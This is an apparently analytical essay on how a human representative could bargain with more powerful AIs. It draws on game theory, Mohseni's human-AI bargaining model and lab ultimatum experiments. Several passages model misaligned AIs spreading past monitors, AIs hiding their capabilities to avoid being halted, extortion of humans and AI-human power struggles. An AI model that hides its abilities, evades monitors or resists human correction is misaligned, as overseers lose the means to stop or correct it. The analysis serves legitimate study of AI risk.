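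With these payoffs, cooperating is the better choice if more than half the partners are punishers. In reality, some partners have far more to offer than others, so Soares weights them by wealth. He doubts that there are enough punishers anywhere, including among distant aliens, to outweigh the gain from taking half the universe.

H needs much less protection if it claims only a small share. In the 100-unit example, leaving H out raises each AI's share from 25 to 33.3 units, so A would keep H in if excluding it meant losing more than 8.3 units of future trade. If H asked for only 3 units in total, a threatened loss of more than 1 unit per AI would be enough.

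Finding anyone to punish A is harder. B and C also gain 8.3 units each by excluding H, and they would lose trade of their own by refusing to deal with A. Barasz and colleagues describe JustBot, a program that cooperates with others only if they cooperate with FairBot, and TrollBot, which cooperates with others only if they cooperate with a program that always defects. Third parties could in principle reward or punish any behavior, so their existence alone doesn't favor H. Barasz and colleagues do not expect either program to arise naturally.

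Reputation may not give other AIs a reason to punish A for exploiting a helpless partner. Among humans, someone who cheats a helpless partner becomes less attractive to everyone else, partly because others can't read the cheat's mind and have to judge by conduct. AIs that can read A's code can see that it exploits partners who can't respond and keeps its word to those who can. *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists*, a guide on the explanatory website Arbital, treats reputation as making it public that one follows a particular algorithm. Learning A's algorithm would reassure a strong AI, which could expect A to keep its word.

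Reputation would help H more if the AIs could observe each other's conduct but could not fully read each other's code. Betraying H would then warn future partners who heard about it. Reputation could also help if the AIs expected their relative power to change unpredictably. An AI that might be the weakest party in a thousand years has a reason to support a rule that protects weak parties who keep their agreements, and to punish those who break it. H would benefit from such a rule unless the AIs wrote it to cover only each other. This seems to be the best case for a reputation effect, but it depends on the AIs being insecure, because a few AIs with safe, lasting positions would have little use for the rule.

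### Refusing unfair offers

Even if H has something to withhold, it needs a way to avoid being offered very little for it. The standard example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide 10 units and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing.

Someone who accepts any positive offer will get very small ones from a proposer who knows this. Someone who refuses everything below 5 avoids that problem, but will get nothing from an honest partner who thinks the fair amount is 4.99. Yudkowsky suggests in *Ultimatum Game* that the responder always accept a fair offer, and accept an unfair one with a probability just low enough that the proposer gains nothing by making it.

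Suppose 5 is fair and the proposer offers 4, keeping 6. If the responder accepts slightly less than 5 times in 6, the proposer expects slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5. It would have done better to offer 5. The same calculation gives the limit for worse offers:

| Offer | Proposer keeps | Responder accepts just under | Responder expects about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 83% | 3.3 |
| 3 | 7 | 71% | 2.1 |
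| 2 | 8 | 63% | 1.3 |
| 1 | 9 | 56% | 0.6 |

The responder loses more than the proposer does, but the aim is to remove the reason for making unfair offers. Two agents who honestly disagree about fairness will still make a deal most of the time.

Yudkowsky proposed an earlier version in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). In that version, an agent accepts a bargain it considers unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one. Neither version defines fairness. The 2013 post assumes a "magical" solution to that problem, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody has derived the later policy from first principles.

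The policy works well for H when all four parties must sign. If the three AIs offer H 10 of the 100 units and keep 90, H can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The AIs can then expect a combined total slightly below the 75 units they would keep by offering H its equal share of 25.

If the AIs can make 98 units without H, H cannot enforce the same claim. To make an unfair offer unprofitable, H would have to refuse often enough to bring the AIs' expected total below the 75 units they would get from a "fair" deal, but they get 98 even if H refuses every time.

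H can still use the policy to defend the 1 unit that Nash's rule gives it against a bloc, but not to raise its share to 25. Nash's rule leaves the bloc with 99. If the bloc offers H only 0.5 and H accepts with probability p, the bloc expects 98 + 1.5p. That is below 99 as long as p is less than two thirds, so the bloc does better by offering the full unit.

The 2013 post already addresses this in a clarification. An agent using the policy has to take into account the other side's costs and other opportunities. If one seller halves an order for paperclips over an unfair price, a buyer who can get the rest from another seller loses nothing.

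A commenter on *A case for fairness enforcing irrational behavior* considers a situation in which Alice decides everything and Bob has no power to punish her. The commenter suggests that if Alice should still be fair, fairness may have to be part of her values rather than her strategy. That seems right, and H is in Bob's position for 98 of the 100 units.

### What full transparency gives up

We have assumed that the other AIs understand the representative completely. This lets it make believable promises, but it also removes an advantage that weak parties often have.

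Suppose a monopolist can produce a good for free and sells it to equal numbers of buyers who value it at 1, 2 and 3 units. If it can't tell them apart, its best single price is 2. For every three buyers, it makes two sales and earns 4 units. The buyer who values the good at 3 gains 1 unit, which economists call an information rent because it depends on the buyer knowing something the seller doesn't. A seller who knew every buyer's value would charge them 1, 2 and 3, earn 6 units and leave them no gain.

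Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2013), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, work out the possible outcomes between these extremes. Depending on what the seller learns, the outcome can be any division in which buyers don't lose, the seller earns at least its single-price profit, and the two sides' total does not exceed the available gains. In the example, the right partial information would lead the seller to serve everyone while still earning only 4, leaving the buyers with 2. So revealing some information can help the buyers, who are the weaker side, even though revealing everything to a seller who sets the price leaves them with nothing.

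H might face the same problem with its 2 units. Suppose H must give up either 0.1 or 0.8 units to make its contribution, and the bloc considers the two equally likely. If the bloc has to make one final offer, it does better to offer 0.8, which H will accept in either case. If H gives up only 0.1, it gains 0.7. A bloc that could read H's mind would offer just over 0.1 in that case.

Nash's bargainers also know everything about each other, yet they split the surplus equally. Full transparency is ruinous only when the better-informed side can also make a final offer that the other side cannot resist, and a representative that visibly follows the refusal policy can resist such an offer.

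### Binding oneself

Transparency also has an advantage, because a party that others can read can prove that it has limited its own options. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), Thomas Schelling argued that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on "the power to bind oneself".

His example is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with someone else, promising to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, so he will refuse. Once the seller sees the bet, she can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Sending an agent with strict instructions can have the same effect, if the other side knows that nobody can change the instructions in time.

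This appears to suit humanity well. Humanity could send a representative with a fixed minimum and no authority to accept less, and the AIs could verify both facts. In the 98-of-100 case, a minimum of 1.9 units would leave the bloc with 98.1, slightly more than 98. A bloc that simply took the larger amount would agree, and H would nearly double its share.

There are two difficulties. Schelling notes that the seller may commit first, and that if both sides commit to incompatible prices, there is no sale. He also imagines a population in which only the members of one cult can make absolutely binding promises, which gives them an advantage over everyone else. Superintelligences that can prove what their code will do would all have the same advantage over anyone who can't make such promises.

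The AIs could also use the refusal policy against H. Yudkowsky argues that someone who meets a robot built to reject anything below 9 out of 10 should offer it 9 no more than about 55 percent of the time. Otherwise everyone would have a reason to build such robots. If the bloc thinks 1 unit is fair for H, it can agree to H's demand for 1.9 units slightly less than 53 percent of the time. H then expects just under 1 unit, so it gains nothing by committing to the demand.

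Schelling also observed that weakness can be a bargaining strength. A government too weak to collect taxes may receive aid that a competent one would not, and a man who threatens to stab himself on a householder's porch unless he is given $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. But these tactics work only if the other party cares what happens to the weak one. The householder doesn't want a man bleeding on the porch, whereas a paperclip maximizer would care only if it affected its paperclips.

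### What a trustworthy party has to sell

Trustworthiness has financial value in ordinary business because people who deal with an unreliable partner spend money on lawyers, inspections, deposits and insurance, and avoid some good deals altogether. Schelling gives the example of two firms that could maximize their joint profit if one compensated the other. If they don't trust each other enough, they may have to settle for a less profitable arrangement.

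Suppose A wants a partner for a project that will produce 10 units. B and H could do the work equally well, but A would have to spend 3 units on monitoring B and nothing on monitoring H. If B is willing to work for almost nothing, A can get nearly 7 units by choosing B. H can therefore charge up to 3 units for what it saves A on enforcement and verification. H has to make its help conditional on the payment, or A would get the saving for free.

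If A can verify B's code for 0.1 units, H can charge no more than 0.1. The FairBot result suggests this could happen, since two programs can reach reliable agreement without a trusted third party. Barasz and colleagues caution that their setup is artificial. It assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code, and the proofs might take impractically long to compute. If real AIs remain partly opaque to each other, a representative that is easy to check could be quite valuable.

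H might be most valuable as a go-between. If A and B could gain 20 units by sharing a facility, but neither trusted the other with the controls, they might pay H to hold them. H would then have some leverage, because the arrangement would stop without it.

The AIs could probably replace H even here. If they can verify that H is honest, they know how to recognize an honest AI and could build another one to the same design. A substitute would reduce what H could demand, as the second market research firm does in Kohlberg and Neyman's example. H could demand something for its honesty only as long as building and checking a substitute took more resources than meeting H's demand.

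## A 2026 model of humans bargaining with an AI that stops needing them

In the worked example, the AIs' ability to manage without humanity was fixed. It would probably grow as AIs learned to do more of the work that humans do now, and Mohseni models how a bargain between humans and AIs would change as it grew. Mohseni uses the model to test the common hope that humans will do well alongside very capable AI because each side will need the other. Biologists call a relationship that benefits both partners a mutualism. Mohseni argues that a mutualism based on exchange will end once AI no longer needs humans, and that humans can then do as well as they did before AI only if the AI cares about them.

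### How the model works

Humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. What humans get out of their share depends on how productive they are, and AI makes them more productive by giving them better technology. Their payoff is

1 − e^(−productivity × share)

which rises steeply at first and then levels off toward 1. Before AI, humans had all the resources and a productivity of 1, for a payoff of 0.63. That is their no-interaction baseline. If AI makes them four times as productive, they can get the same 0.63 from a quarter of the resources, so the share they need to match their pre-AI payoff is 0.25.

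The AI's output is its capability multiplied by the resources it keeps, as long as humans receive enough to sustain their work, institutions and infrastructure. If they receive less, that output is multiplied by the AI's independence, which ranges from 0, where the AI produces nothing without humans, to 1, where it produces just as much without them.

If bargaining fails, humans lose some fraction of their pre-AI payoff, and the AI may lose some fraction of its potential output. Otherwise they follow a version of Nash's rule that gives extra weight to the side with more bargaining power. Bargaining power represents advantages such as patience and speed. The AI's alignment, from 0 to 1, is the weight it puts on the human payoff instead of its own output. An AI with an alignment of 0 gives humans resources only in exchange for what they provide.

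### What humans can get by exchange

Start with an AI that has no alignment. If it takes everything and works alone, it makes its capability times its independence. If it works with humans, it makes its capability times whatever share it keeps. It therefore gains from working with them only if their share is less than 1 minus its independence. For humans to gain as well, their share has to be more than 0.25, and it also has to be large enough to sustain their work. A deal that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other exists only when

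independence < 1 − the larger of the two shares

If humans can sustain their work on less than 0.25, the limit is 0.75. If they need 0.3, the limit falls to 0.7.

An AI with a capability of 10 and an independence of 0.6 makes 6 units alone. If it leaves humans 25% of the resources, it makes 7.5. Both sides gain from any human share between 25% and 40%. With an independence of 0.8, the AI would make 8 units alone, so it would never leave humans more than 20%, which gives them a payoff of only 0.55.

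Capability makes no difference to this limit. An AI with a capability of 1,000 and an independence of 0.6 makes 600 alone or 750 with humans, so it faces the same choice on a larger scale. More capable AI is a problem for humans in this model only if it also needs them less. Mohseni assumes it will, because AI might eventually do all the work humans do and robots might run the whole supply chain for computing. If new tasks for humans kept appearing, AI might always need them, and the model would predict a much better outcome.

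The 100-unit example has the same limit. A bloc that can make 98 units without H has an independence of 0.98 and would give H at most the remaining 2 units.

Humans can get more if they can destroy some of the AI's output. The most the AI would accept giving them is then 1 minus its independence, plus the fraction they could destroy. An AI with an independence of 0.9 would normally leave them no more than 0.1, but if they could destroy a fifth of its output, it would accept leaving them up to 0.3. At full independence, the threat of destruction is their only leverage, and they must be able to destroy more than a quarter of the AI's output to stay above their baseline.

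That fraction shrinks as the AI grows. If humans can always destroy 5 units, they can destroy half the output of an AI with a capability of 10, but only 0.5 percent of the output of one with a capability of 1,000. The larger AI would give up at most 0.5 percent of the resources to avoid the damage, and humans would get a payoff of about 0.02. Even where humans' threat is large enough to protect them, the relationship is no longer a mutualism, because the AI would be better off if humans did not exist.

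### Losing from a deal that could have helped both sides

Even when a good deal exists, humans may not get it. If the talks fail, they can't return to the world before AI. They might lose a war, or the AI might outbid them for land, energy and materials. Their disagreement point is then below their baseline, so, like the shopkeeper paying the protection gang, they may accept a deal that leaves them worse off than before.

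In another case, the AI again has an independence of 0.6, failed talks would halve humans' pre-AI payoff to 0.32, and humans can sustain their work on very little. With equal bargaining power, the model gives humans 23 percent of the resources and a payoff of 0.60, slightly less than they had before AI. Yet the AI would have gained from any deal that left them less than 40 percent. If failed talks left humans' pre-AI payoff intact, the same rule would give them 32 percent.

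Bargaining power can matter even more than dependence. If the AI had nearly all the bargaining power, humans in this example would get about 9.5 percent of the resources, just enough to match what they would have if talks failed. They would get the same share even if the AI could produce nothing without them.

Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of the model's parameters. A deal that would benefit both sides was possible in 62 percent of them, but bargaining produced one in only 37 percent. These figures depend on the ranges chosen for the parameters and are not probabilities. In another example, humans are three times as productive as before and all the AI's advantages grow together. Exchange could in principle protect humans until the AI's independence reaches 0.67, but it stops doing so at about 0.34 because by then the AI bargains too well.

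These results have a technical weakness. The AI's output jumps when humans receive enough to sustain their work, so the set of possible outcomes lacks the shape that Nash's proof requires, and using his rule becomes the modeler's choice. That choice doesn't change the limit on what exchange can achieve, which depends only on what each side would have without the other.

### Rival AIs and replaceable humans

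People might hope to escape the AI's bargaining power by having several AIs compete for their help. In the model, two or more AIs bid to be the only one that works with humans. The winner gets full productivity, and the losers work alone. The AIs raise their bids until winning is no better than losing, which happens when the human share equals 1 minus the AIs' independence.

When AIs compete for what humans supply, humans get the full value of what they add. At an independence of 0.6, they get 40 percent of the resources. At 0.95 they get only 5 percent, and at full independence they get nothing, however many AIs are bidding, because competition does not make the AIs need what humans supply. Copies of one model, or several models that the same company runs, might not compete at all.

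The economics writer Noah Smith has argued that humans could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything, because the supply of AI will be limited. In the model, this means the AI's independence stays below 1. That helps humans, but with a productivity of 4, they must also add more than a quarter of the AI's output, and the AI must be unable to get the same help more cheaply from other humans.

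That last condition is hard to meet. Suppose two identical countries can each supply something the AI can't do without, and each would have a payoff of 0.32 without a deal. If one asks for 0.60, the other can win the deal by asking for 0.59, and so on until both are asking for 0.32. Neither gets back to its baseline of 0.63, even though the AI would give up much more if it had to. To reach that baseline, they would need to sell jointly, or one of them would need to control the entire supply.

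This matters for proposals to keep leverage over AI by controlling chips and data centers, since the leverage would belong to whoever controlled them. In Mohseni's example, 5 percent of people control what the AI depends on. They stay above their baseline until the AI's independence passes 0.92, even if its alignment is zero. Everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 to stay above theirs when the AI's independence is 0.5. The example assumes that everyone else bargains less well and would lose more if talks failed. If they matched the 5 percent on both, they would also need no alignment when independence is 0.5.

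### How much the AI would have to care

At full independence, and without a serious threat, exchange cannot keep humans above their baseline. The AI would have to value their payoff for its own sake. To give humans the share they need, it gives up output equal to its capability times that share, and humans gain 0.63. This is worth it to the AI only if its alignment is greater than

(capability × share needed) ÷ (capability × share needed + 0.63)

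This bound holds under any bargaining rule. The requirement is higher if the AI has all the bargaining power, because it then chooses how much to give and stops once another unit for humans is worth less to it than another unit for itself. These are the figures when humans need a share of 0.25:

| Capability | Alignment needed under any bargaining rule | Alignment needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
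|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.975 | 0.985 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.999 |

The alignment figure of 0.997 depends on the choice of units, so it may be less demanding than it sounds. The human payoff can never exceed 1, while the AI's output can reach 1,000. Mohseni warns that a particular alignment value means nothing without a choice of units, and puts more weight on the claim that the required alignment keeps rising toward 1 as capability grows.

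That claim depends on the paper's "premise of insatiable goals", which says that as AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from another unit of resources must grow without limit relative to the value humans would get from that unit. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible meets this condition because it can make more paperclips from each ton of metal as its technology improves. The premise fails for an AI that judges its success by the fraction of its potential output that it achieves. Giving up a quarter of the resources lowers that fraction by 0.25 however capable the AI is, and the bound stays at about 0.28.

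The alignment the model requires therefore depends heavily on the premise that the value of the AI's goal grows with its capability. In Mohseni's parameter search, no combination needed an alignment of 0.9 or more without that premise. Among the cases where the AI had a strong position in every respect, the median requirement was 0.51 without the premise and 0.98 with it.

The AI would also have to care about human welfare itself. If it instead learned to care about a measurable proxy that tracked welfare only half as strongly, an alignment of 0.9 would have the same effect as one of 0.82.

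Keeping a whole population of AIs aligned is harder still. Suppose aligned AIs leave humans a quarter of the resources, misaligned ones leave nothing, and AIs that keep more resources spread faster. Misaligned AIs will then take over unless penalties take more than a quarter of their resources on average. Monitors that catch half of them and confiscate 40 percent of their resources impose an average penalty of only 20 percent. Confiscating 60 percent would raise the average to 30 percent and keep misaligned AIs rare. But if the monitors are drawn from the same population, detection gets worse as misaligned AIs spread, and once they make up more than a sixth of the population, monitoring can no longer stop them.

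### Would an independent AI bother to harm humans?

An AI that doesn't need humans might leave them alone. Mohseni accepts that if it could get everything it wanted without touching what humans have, they would keep their baseline, so the mutualism would end without making anyone worse off. Humans lose only if the AI wants resources they are using, as an AI with insatiable goals would. It could outbid them for energy and farmland without having to attack them.

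Matthew Barnett (2024), in a comment on his post *Consider granting AIs freedom*, argues that as humans lost influence, harming them would become easier but also "less important". He gives the example of hunter-gatherers, who almost never stand in the way of anyone's plans today. If they ran the world's major governments, people who disagreed with them would have a reason to oppose them.

Barnett considers the reply that humans might be more like wild animals, which people kill as a side effect of clearing forests. He thinks humans would fare better because they can negotiate and trade, and might enhance themselves to keep up. He also expects AIs to develop norms against harming weaker agents, since today's AIs could one day be the weaker ones. As with reputation, this incentive would matter little to AIs whose positions were safe.

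Steven Byrnes, arguing with Barnett in the comments, was more worried about extortion. A group of AIs might agree to spare humans in exchange for most of what they own, which both sides would prefer to war. The same AIs, or different ones, could return five minutes later and demand much more. Barnett answered that AI would create so much wealth that even extortion would probably leave humans better off than if AI had never existed. He acknowledged that he had not fully defended this.

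In the model, a larger total does not by itself raise what humans get, because an AI with strong bargaining power leaves them only what they would have if talks failed or what it takes to keep them working, whichever is more. A defense would therefore need to show that growth improves their fallback or that the AI cares about them.

Growth does reduce the share of resources needed to support humans. Suppose the AI's capability rises from 10 to 1,000 and human productivity rises just as quickly, from 4 to 400. Humans then need only 0.25 percent of the resources to match their old payoff, and the minimum alignment stays at 0.80 instead of rising to 0.997. The ability to destroy 5 units also becomes useful again, because 5 units is 0.5 percent of the AI's output, twice what humans now need.

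I think this is the most hopeful possibility in the model. Mohseni replies that technology can reduce the land, food and energy people need only up to a point, while an open-ended goal can use any amount. An AI with no alignment, no need for humans and nothing to fear from them would not leave them even 0.25 percent. But the argument suggests that humans with modest needs could get by if the AI cared about them slightly or they had a little leverage, especially if they were bargaining over galaxies rather than a single planet.

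The paper agrees with Barnett about humans who want only to consume, if the AI's goal is bounded. It disagrees about humans who also want to be able to correct the AI. Suppose control makes up half of what humans care about, and would give them a 50 percent chance of correcting an AI that is close to achieving everything it wants. If the AI has all the bargaining power, it will accept human control only if its alignment, or how much it cares about humans, is at least 0.5. If the chance of correction is 10 percent, an alignment of 0.17 is enough. More effective oversight requires a more caring AI, because the AI has more to lose by accepting it.

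Some very unequal partnerships in nature have lasted, such as the one between our cells and the mitochondria that power them, but these also depend on continued need. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do the one thing it still needed them for. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half once people had tractors and cars. Domesticated species can also survive because people control their breeding, but few people would want that arrangement for humanity.

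Mohseni applies the same test to Robin Hanson's hope that shared laws will protect humans and to Salib and Goldstein's (2026) proposal to give AIs legal rights, asking who would enforce the rules once humans had no leverage.

### Fixing the terms while leverage lasts

Humans may be able to stop the AI's development before it becomes independent, which gives them leverage they won't have later. Suppose the AI has a capability of 2 and humans have a productivity of 3. If humans get 54 percent of the resources, their payoff is 0.80 and the AI makes 0.92 units. If development continues, the AI's capability will rise to 100 and human productivity to 10. A 17 percent share would then give humans a payoff of 0.82, and the AI would make 83 units, so both sides would gain.

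But by then the AI might not need humans, and humans might lose 80 percent of their pre-AI payoff if talks failed. The AI would have no reason to give them 17 percent, and they would end up with 0.13 units. If humans expect this, they will stop development, and the AI will remain at 0.92 units. If the AI can commit in advance to giving them the 17 percent, they will let development continue.

The same problem can cause wars. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) argued that because fighting is costly, there will usually be a settlement that both sides would prefer to war. One obstacle to reaching it is that a rising power can't credibly promise not to demand more once it is stronger, so the declining power may attack while it still can. Fearon stresses that the declining power may do this even if it doesn't expect to be attacked later, because it "fears the peace it will have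 to accept". In 1914, Russia might have liked to promise Austria and Germany that it would not use its growing army to push harder in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced that promise. Once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to give way.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than the surplus from avoiding a fight. Suppose humans have a 60 percent chance of winning a war now, and a war would destroy 20 percent of the resources. By fighting, they can expect 48 percent (0.6 × 0.8). If their chance will soon fall to 30 percent, the AI could later expect 56 percent (0.7 × 0.8) from a war, so it will insist on at least that much, leaving humans no more than 44. If humans care mostly about the long run, they will fight now. A permanent even split would be better for both sides than war, but the AI would abandon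 it after becoming stronger. If the humans' chance of winning would fall only to 40 percent, they could keep 52 percent by waiting and would have no reason to fight.

AI makes large shifts of this kind likely. Goldstein points out in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that AI capabilities can improve suddenly and that AIs may increasingly improve themselves. The two sides would also bargain over some things that change their relative power, such as an AI's right to improve itself or a human off-switch. A compromise that allowed a little self-improvement would make the AI a little stronger in the next round.

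Partial alignment doesn't necessarily solve this problem. In a computed example, Mohseni finds that humans halt development wastefully in 65 percent of possible futures when the AI has no alignment, but in 86 percent when its alignment is 0.8. A fairly caring AI gives humans a very good deal at first, so they have more to lose if it becomes strong enough to offer a worse one. The problem disappears only when alignment is above about 0.995.

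Humans also need to know when to halt. Suppose they would stop any AI they knew was highly capable. An AI that values continuing at 10 units, and has a 30 percent chance of getting caught if it hides its abilities, will hide them if doing so loses it less than 7 units. An aligned AI has the same incentive, because it too wants to continue, so humans could not infer from hiding whether an AI was misaligned.

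A commitment device would have to bind an AI that might later be able to outwit whoever enforces it. The terms also depend on bargaining power when the two sides agree on them, so they should agree early. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports an argument that an AI strong enough to consider seizing power, but unsure of success, might prefer a deal, so the best time may be when an AI is in that position.

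### What a representative would change

Most of the model treats the AIs as one party, so it applies most directly to a bloc. A loyal representative could improve humans' bargaining power, but it would not make the bloc need humans or give them a way to damage it. The model treats bargaining power as separate from both. In the example with an independence of 0.6, replacing hopeless human negotiators with an equally skilled representative would raise humanity's share from 9.5 percent to 23 percent, still slightly below the human baseline. At full independence, with no threat and no alignment, the same skill would gain humans nothing.

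A representative could also stop people from undercutting each other if they all sold what they had to offer through it. It could read the AIs' code, so an AI could no longer hide its capabilities.

The model applies much less to AIs that are competing for control. The model's rivals bid for what humans supply, whereas in the voting example H gained its share by turning a losing coalition into a winning one. An AI might need no human labor and still need H's 3 percent of the power to defeat another AI. Mohseni does not model coalitions of this kind, so the result that humans get nothing once an AI is fully independent of them may not hold while such a contest lasts.

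When the paper does consider several AIs that care about humans, each gives only if every AI that cares more has already given everything it has. The representative cares the most, so AIs with a mild concern for humans would give nothing until it had given everything. This may not matter much if the representative has little to give, but humanity could not count on adding its own resources to what the other AIs would have contributed anyway.

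The representative may be most valuable in the earlier bargain, when humans can still halt development but can't tell whether an AI will keep its promise. It could check the AI's code and confirm that the AI would still leave humans their 17 percent after it stopped needing them. A representative that arrives later could check such a promise just as well, but the AIs would have little reason to make one.

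## Laboratory bargaining games with a player who can be left out

In Mohseni's model, humans get nothing from an AI that doesn't need them, fear them or care about them. People often treat weak parties better than that. For over thirty years, economists have paid volunteers to divide real money in groups where one member has little or no power. The results give some idea of what a seat in bargaining is worth by itself.

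Human players in laboratory games care about fairness, and the AIs that H would face may not. If the weak player gets a large share, fairness could be the whole reason, so AIs might give less. A small share is better evidence of how AIs would bargain, because bargainers who don't care about fairness would probably give even less.

### A third player with no say

Most of these experiments build on the ultimatum game. Güth and van Damme (1998), in *Information, Strategic Behavior and Fairness in Ultimatum Bargaining*, added a third player, Z, who makes no decisions. Player X divides 120 points among X, Y and Z, and has to give Y and Z at least 5 points each. If Y refuses the division, all three get zero.

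The players were 216 students in Tilburg, who produced 540 divisions. Y saw the whole proposal in some rounds, only Y's own share in others, and only Z's share in the rest. Everyone knew which of the three applied. These were the typical results once players had some experience:

| What Y could see | Points for Y | Points for Z |
|---|---|---|
| The whole proposal | About 40 | About 10 |
| Only Y's own share | About 40 | Close to the minimum of 5 |
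| Only Z's share | Close to the minimum of 5 | More than Y |

Z is a null player, like H when the AIs can make all 100 units without it. When Y could see Z's share, Z got about 8 percent of the points, and X, the proposer, was required to give half of that. Most of the other half disappeared when Y could not see Z's share, so it was not simple generosity. Güth and van Damme concluded that proposers gave Z something because they thought Y might refuse on Z's behalf.

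Experienced responders in the role of Y never refused an offer purely for Z's sake, so Z got its extra points because X misjudged what Y cared about. AIs that can read each other's code would not make that mistake for long.

In the last row of the table, Y, who had a veto, did worse than Z, who did not. Y could still refuse, and in the groups that rotated through all three conditions it refused 18 of 108 divisions, compared with 1 when it saw everything and 3 when it saw only its own share. But Y had to guess what it was refusing, using Z's share as a clue. It took a very low share as a sign that X was greedy and a fairly high one as a sign that X was only pretending to be generous. X therefore had a reason to give Z a moderate amount and Y almost nothing. If humanity had a veto, a representative able to read the whole agreement would protect it from ending up in Y's position.

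Güth, Schmidt and Sutter (2007), in *Bargaining outside the lab*, ran a three-person bargaining experiment with 5,132 readers of the German weekly *Die Zeit* and found that students in the laboratory made rather similar decisions to the readers. Among the readers, older people and women cared more about equal divisions, and those who took part online were more self-regarding than those who used mail or fax.

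### Refusing on someone else's behalf

In Güth and van Damme's game, a responder could protest Z's share only by giving up about 40 points, and Z lost its points too. Responders might have cared about Z but thought a protest futile or not worth the loss. Kagel and Wolfe (2000), in *Tests of Difference Aversion to Explain Anomalies in Simple Bargaining Games*, changed what a refusal did to the third player.

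In one laboratory game, a player proposed how to divide $15 among herself and two others. A random draw then determined which of the two others had the veto. If that player refused, he and the proposer got nothing, but the player without the veto received a consolation prize of $0, $1, $3 or $12, depending on the session. The four sessions had 117 participants and ran for ten rounds each.

The $12 prize should have made a large difference to anyone who compares themselves with the whole group. In a model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, people value their own payoff minus a penalty for being behind others, and α measures how much they mind being behind. If the proposer keeps $9 and offers the others $3 each, accepting is worth 3 − 3α to the responder, and refusing is worth −½α × the bystander's prize. With no prize, the responder refuses if α is above 1. With a $3 prize, the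 responder refuses only if α is above 2. With a $12 prize, refusing is worth −6α, so the responder should never refuse.

When the prize was $12, responders refused 28 percent of offers of about $3, the same as the average for offers of that size across all four sessions. Their refusal rates for all offers were 21, 15, 18 and 22 percent as the prize rose from $0 to $12.

Some responders may have refused more often so that the bystander would gain, while others refused less often out of envy, and these effects could have canceled out. Kagel and Wolfe also ran a session in which the bystander lost $10 whenever the responder refused. The refusal rate was 14 percent, and the difference in refusal rates was not statistically significant after they adjusted for offer size. That session had only 21 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect. Still, the responders seem to have treated the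 game as a dispute with the proposer and largely ignored how their choice affected the bystander.

These results are evidence against the hope that some AI with a real veto would hold out for H's share. Responders in these games had ordinary human sympathies and only a few dollars at stake, yet they hardly ever paid to help a third party. An AI could care more about humans than these players cared about strangers, but then humanity's protection would come from the AI's values and have little to do with H's seat.

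Responders were much more willing to refuse on their own behalf. Their behavior can be compared with Yudkowsky's policy of refusing unfair offers just often enough to make them unprofitable. If an equal three-way split of $5 each is fair, the policy gives these limits:

| Proposer keeps | How often people accepted | The policy accepts just under | Proposer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 99% | (fair offer) | $4.96 |
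| $7 | 89% | 71% | $6.24 |
| $10 | 64% | 50% | $6.44 |
| $13 | 15% | 38% | $1.95 |

People punished extreme greed more than the policy requires and moderate greed less. A proposer could therefore earn over a dollar more by keeping $7 or $10 than by splitting equally, whereas the policy would have limited the proposer to $5 at most either way. A representative with a veto over the whole sum could do better than these players just by refusing more consistently.

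The bystander in this game also did far better than Z. Proposers kept a little over $7 on average, and 71 percent of their offers gave the other two players equal amounts, so each could expect roughly a quarter of the money, compared with the twelfth that Z had received. The most likely reason is that the proposer had to make her offer before learning who would have the veto. Kagel and Wolfe designed the game that way to have this effect.

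H might benefit from the same uncertainty. If the AIs had to settle the division before they knew whose consent they would need, each would have a selfish reason to give H a share. That reason disappears if they can already tell that they will never need H's consent, or if they can postpone the division until they know.

### Strong positions and fair splits

Experiments with outside options also test whether people bargain by their real alternatives or by what seems fair. An experiment by Binmore and colleagues supported the principle that an option to leave matters only if someone would use it.

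It is harder to say why their players behaved that way. When someone's outside option is worth less than half the money, the principle and a taste for equality both predict a roughly equal split, so players who split evenly might be following the strategic argument or might just think that half is fair. The predictions differ only when the option is worth more than half, because the principle then gives the other side less than an equal share.

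An earlier experiment by the same three economists shows how fragile a preference for equality can be. Van Damme, Binmore and colleagues (2014) describe it in *How Werner Güth's ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior*. The first player demanded a share of a sum. If the second player refused, the sum shrank to a quarter, and the second player then made the offer. Refusing could bring the second player at most 25 percent of the original sum, so a first player who cared only about money could demand 75 percent. In the first round, first players demanded 50 percent. When the second players then took over the first player's role, their demands reached 75 percent.

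Werner Güth and Reinhard Tietz suspected that the theory had succeeded only because a split of 75 to 25 is still socially acceptable. They tested more extreme versions:

| What is left after a refusal | First player's demand in theory | Average demand |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 67% |
| 90% | 10% | 59% |

In theory, the first player should demand nine tenths of the money in one version and one tenth in the other, a difference of 80 percentage points. In practice, first players asked for two thirds in the first case and more than half in the second, a difference of 8 points.

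Experiments with people will therefore tend to understate how much a weak position reduces a player's share. If bargainers without a sense of fairness played the same two games, their demands should be much closer to 90 and 10. The same goes for H. The gap between what Z got in Tilburg and what the Shapley value gives a null player may reflect the students' sense of fairness more than Z's situation.

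### When any two of three can agree

A player whose agreement is sometimes useful can still be weak because others could replace it. This is closer to H's position among rival AIs, where any two parties have enough power to take everything. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, studied such a game with 2,234 people in the United States.

Groups of three played ten rounds, each with 12 points to divide. Any two players, or all three, could finalize a division by agreeing on it for ten seconds. Each point was worth about 25 pence at the start of a round and lost value steadily until it was worth nothing after two minutes.

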